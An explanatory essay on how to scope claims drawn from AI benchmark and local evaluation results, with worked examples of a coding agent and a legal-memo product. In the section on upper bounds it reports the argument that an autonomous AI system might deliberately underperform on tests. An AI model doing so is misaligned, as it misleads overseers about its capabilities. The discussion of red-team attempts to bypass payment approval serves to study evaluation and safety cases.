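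Suppose two systems each draft 200 memos. The low-scoring system produces 90 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 86. The high-scoring system produces 10, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 4. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defective drafts overall, so someone who applies that 90% rate to each system would expect 9 defective final memos from the low-scoring system and 1 from the high-scoring one. The actual numbers are 4 and 6, so they would be wrong about which system leaves fewer defective memos. To find this error, they would need to know how the systems fail.

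### The legal-research case

Reynolds works through a full example with invented figures. An employment-law firm in Ontario is considering a product that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos. The product's model has a high score on a legal reasoning benchmark. The firm wants memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

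The firm freezes the model, index, prompts and review instructions, and takes 200 recent requests of each kind. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo has to cite. The product drafts each memo twice, once normally and once with similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Graders count the defective memos before and after the lawyers' review. A memo is defective if a cited source can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the text, or if a required authority is missing.

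The firm sets its standard in advance. It will approve a use if the 95% upper limit on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no final memo has a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It will reject a use if the lower limit is above 3% or if any final memo has such a citation.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% limit | Citations leading nowhere after review | Status |
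|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The firm can claim that reviewed memos on termination clauses meet its standard under normal conditions. It can't extend the claim to unreviewed drafts, another office or a later version of the product. It also can't pool results from the two kinds of request, since good results on one do not make up for bad results on the other.

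The study doesn't show whether the benchmark score predicted any of this, because the firm tested only one product and the score was the same for every request. Finding out would require testing several products with different scores on the same requests. Reynolds says the local study *replaces* the inference from the benchmark. Similarly, the payments company's test on 200 of its own tickets makes the model's SWE-bench score largely irrelevant to its decision.

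### Can, usually, always and cannot

The wording of a claim determines what evidence it needs. One success is enough to support "the agent can fix this kind of bug", but not "the agent fixes this kind of bug".

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can | The agent can rename a database field used in ten files | One success, with a check for leaked answers and lax grading | Repeated failure, which is weak evidence |
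| It usually does | The agent solves most small fixes | A random sample of the target tasks in a fixed harness | A sample with a clearly lower success rate |
| It always does | The agent's code never sends a payment twice | A test of every case, or knowledge of the system that rules out failure | One failure |
| It cannot | Nobody could use the agent to get round payment approval | A reason why no way of using the model would work | One success |

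Readers easily confuse the claims that a model can do a task, usually does it, and always does it. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of an Erdős conjecture shows that it can settle an open problem, but its official success rate was 2 in 68. A long run of successes supports "usually" but not "always", because a finite sample can miss rare failures.

Failure on a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested, because a poor harness, a faulty test or a safety filter can also cause failure.

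A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test was unlikely to bring that capability out. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability. A failure lowers that probability to 41% if the test would reveal the capability 30% of the time, and to about 5% if it would reveal it 95% of the time. A report of a failure should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability.

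### Lower bounds, and upper bounds under stated effort

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with further training, better tools or a new way of prompting. No accepted method shows when testers have found the limit of what a model can do.

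Their main example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. That model is long out of date, but harness changes can also affect newer models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled in 2026 when OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory.

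A test result can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not on how often it will succeed elsewhere. The agent's success rate at another firm could be lower than the 90% it achieved on the payments company's small fixes.

The argument against upper bounds is convincing for claims about everything a model could ever do, but many decisions need only a narrower claim. Suppose the payments company worries that a dishonest employee could use the agent to get round payment approval. Its security team spends two weeks trying, with every tool employees have, and fails in all 300 attempts. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attempts is below about 1%. This is a *conditional upper bound* because it holds for a stated amount of effort, skill and access.

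The company then has to argue that a dishonest employee would have no better methods than its security team. It also has to consider how many times an employee could try. If the true success rate were 0.1% per attempt, the team would have had a 74% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts, but an employee who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of argument in principle for human misuse. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over attackers, for example by testing a version of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. It is also hard to show that evaluators have an advantage over a state whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of the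 standard.

They reject the argument when an AI system acts on its own, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator brought out, or deliberately do badly on the test. In those cases there is no human attacker whose skill the testers could use as a benchmark for their own effort.

Testers can strengthen a conditional bound by reporting results at several levels of effort. If success rises from 5% to 20% to 45% with each tenfold increase in effort, there is no sign of a ceiling. If it stays at 20% through two such increases, more effort of the same kind will probably not help much. A new method could still help, as Naptime's scaffolding did, so the bound should apply only until better methods appear.

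### Declared assumptions

Authors often leave out the assumptions that connect tested tasks to untested ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make AI developers publish and justify theirs, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For a claim that an existing model is safe, they list three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
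- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks that they stand for.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities, or at least as much as the relevant attackers could.

Claims about future models require seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does, early enough for testers to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can rigorously justify this assumption at present.

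The second assumption is different when the claim is that a model is useful. A safety case requires that failure on the test implies failure on the real task, whereas the payments company needs success on the test to make success on the real task likely. A test can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For instance, a very easy test may provide good evidence that models that fail it are harmless, but poor evidence that models that pass it are useful.

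Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to halt development if they can't justify their assumptions. They think several of these assumptions can't be justified today, so this would stop much frontier work that relies on evaluations for its safety case. One can reject that conclusion and still agree that developers should disclose their assumptions, because people who don't know that a forecast assumes an unchanged mix of tickets won't think to check the mix.

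### What reporting formats make authors disclose

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The several formats available for stating a claim differ in what an author can leave out.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines existing records of benchmarks, models and test runs. Each score has a full path that identifies the benchmark, the part of it used and the metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on one part of MATH-500. The cards also flag missing settings, sparse documentation and conflicting reports, and they show who reported each score. No field is compulsory, but readers can see which ones are blank.

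In one database of benchmark results, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. No entry for an agent benchmark recorded the limits on the agent. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled, though this partly reflects gaps in the database, which had a matching description to draw on for only 211 of its 635 benchmarks. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party.

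An *estimand* is the quantity that a study tries to estimate. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts estimand statements from the guidelines for clinical trials. A researcher using these statements has to state the population of tasks, how the data was collected and cleaned, the metric, how the results are combined, and how the study estimates the quantity and its uncertainty. For example, NIST distinguishes between two estimands when it separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over similar questions.

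Which model looks better can depend on the population of tasks. On a test of following format instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, compared with 80% and 45% for Mistral 7B. If 70% of a buyer's tasks are easy, Llama would succeed on 72% overall and Mistral on 70%. If 30% are easy, Mistral would succeed on 56% and Llama on 52%.

The conclusion also depends on how results are combined. Binette and Reiter compared two methods of predicting Californian house prices by their average squared error. The standard check, which used only the 2,000 neighbourhoods in the training sample, picked the worse method about 75% of the time. This happened because a few extreme neighbourhoods outside the sample produced errors large enough to dominate the average, including predicted prices of minus several million dollars.

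In 2017, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper in the social sciences include a statement of "constraints on generality", in which authors name the people, materials and procedures they expect a result to apply to, and explain why. A similar statement for AI would have to name the target tasks and explain why the tested tasks represent them.

| Format | What the author has to disclose | What the author can leave out |
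|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Card | Nothing, but missing settings and sources are visible | The untested tasks that the result is supposed to cover |
| Estimand statement | Population, data, metric, method of combining results, uncertainty | Why the result should hold for a different population |
| Scope statement | The target population and the reasons for choosing it | Numbers, and what would prove the claim wrong |
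| Reynolds's declaration | Source, target, likely causes of failure, decision rule, events that reopen the claim | Little, but it has 13 fields and is costly to complete |

All of these formats are more useful if the author also keeps the results for individual items. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual items changed by nearly seven. If scores fell on items that resemble a buyer's tasks, the buyer couldn't tell from the average.

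### A form for the claim

A usable form can combine the scope statement's reasons with the estimand's precision and Reynolds's conditions for defeat, in nine entries. For the software-maintenance agent, whose figures come from the reweighted test of 200 tickets, it might look like this:

| Entry | Software-maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| System and harness | One fixed model version in the company's coding tool, with its usual instructions and permission to ask engineers questions; one patch per ticket |
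| Source tasks | 200 past tickets: 120 small fixes, 60 multi-file changes, 20 changes that need undocumented context |
| Target tasks | All maintenance tickets that arrive from January to March 2027 |
| Known differences | (1) The test has too many small fixes. (2) The target tickets are newer. (3) Busy engineers will review the patches. (4) The test has no database migrations. |
| Assumption bridging each | (1) Within each kind, test tickets are as hard as new ones. (2) The mix of tickets and the coding rules stay the same. (3) Reviewers keep to the test's standard. (4) None, so success on migrations could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. |
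| Estimate with uncertainty | 46% of patches acceptable on the tested kinds, give or take 10 points; 33% to 60% over all tickets |
| Untested share | 10% of tickets |
| Defeating evidence | Engineers accept at most 26%, or at least 67%, of patches for 200 randomly chosen new tickets |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, instructions or coding rules change |

The company expects its engineers to accept between 33% and 60% of the agent's patches in the first quarter of 2027, if the listed assumptions hold. It can claim that the agent usually succeeds at small fixes, where the rate was 90%, but not at software maintenance as a whole.

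The thresholds for rejecting the forecast allow for chance variation in the new sample. If engineers accept 26% of 200 patches, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 32%, just below the forecast range. An acceptance rate of 67% would be good news, but it would still show that the forecast was wrong. The company should also set thresholds for each kind of ticket because, in the overall rate, an error on small fixes could cancel out an opposite error on multi-file changes.

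The expiry date matters because the assumptions behind a claim can stop being true. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single common factor explained 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Anyone using that factor to predict untested results would have needed to recheck it. A claim about an AI system also needs a route for correction. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw a comparison with medicine, where regulators responded to reports of heart inflammation in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by adding a warning and adjusting the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

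Filling in the whole form takes both the developer, which knows when the model changes, and the company, which alone knows its tickets. If the developer won't disclose changes to the model, the company can't tell when its claim has expired, so it should set an early expiry date.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Reynolds reports that a legal-research product was advertised as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This claims that the citations are always free of hallucinations, but it was supported by a fact about one component, which retrieves documents from a trusted database. In a preregistered evaluation in 2025, Magesh and colleagues found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

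Read strictly, the slogan may cover only whether each link leads to a real document. That could be true of a tool that often cites real cases for things they don't support. Most buyers would understand a much broader promise. A version based on the evaluation would look like this:

| Entry | Legal-research tool |
|---|---|
| System and harness | One vendor's tool, in the version that Magesh and colleagues tested |
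| Source tasks | The queries in their evaluation |
| Target tasks | Research requests from lawyers at the buyer's firm |
| Known differences | (1) Researchers chose the queries. (2) The vendor may have updated the tool. (3) Lawyers will check the answers. |
| Assumption bridging each | (1) The firm's requests are about as hard as the queries, which nobody has tested. (2) None; a new version needs a new test. (3) None; the estimate covers the tool's answers, not the lawyers' final work. |
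| Estimate with uncertainty | Hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, with a margin based on the number of queries; no estimate for the firm |
| Untested share | All of the firm's own requests |
| Defeating evidence | A random sample of the firm's requests puts the 95% upper limit on hallucinations below 17% |
| Expiry date | The next change to the model or the database |

The rewritten claim is probably already out of date, so a buyer in late 2026 should not rely on either the 17% figure or the slogan. A vendor that wants to advertise its citations could check 300 randomly chosen answers from the current version. If every link led to a real document, the vendor could claim that fewer than about 1% of answers to similar queries contain broken links.

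### Boilerplate and false precision

Developers could easily fill in forms like this with boilerplate such as "results may not generalise to other settings", which is true of any test and therefore useless. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation that they have to fill in by hand. Software could copy the model version, settings and limits from the test logs, so authors would only have to write the parts that need judgement.

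Readers can check whether an entry is boilerplate by asking if it would still be true in a report on a different model. Reynolds requires every entry to give a value, a sampling rule or a named document. The entry for defeating evidence is the hardest to fill with boilerplate, because it has to name a result that would show the author's claim to be wrong.

Reynolds acknowledges that an author could still complete every field using a poor test, or keep narrowing a claim until it passes. Writing the claim down before seeing the results makes narrowing harder, and a reader can ask whether the narrow claim is useful. How much evidence is enough remains an open question. In its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would justify relying on an evaluation outside its tested settings, and what would falsify such a claim.

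The other common objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The range of 33% to 60% allows for sampling error and the untested migrations, but not for possible errors in the other assumptions. A modest error in the assumed mix of tickets would move the 46% by several points. The law firm's labels are fragile too, because one fewer defective memo out of 200 would have changed "unresolved" to "supported".

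These are reasons to publish the counts and a few alternative calculations with the estimate, and to write "unknown" where nobody knows. They don't justify going back to "the agent can maintain our software", because that claim is just as uncertain and readers can't see the uncertainty.

The effort put into testing should also match the stakes. Reynolds suggests that a firm without the resources for a full study could check some closed files, run the system alongside ordinary work for a while and keep a log of incidents. The payments company could do this with 60 old tickets, which would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and claim only that the agent is worth using for drafts that an engineer will read in full.
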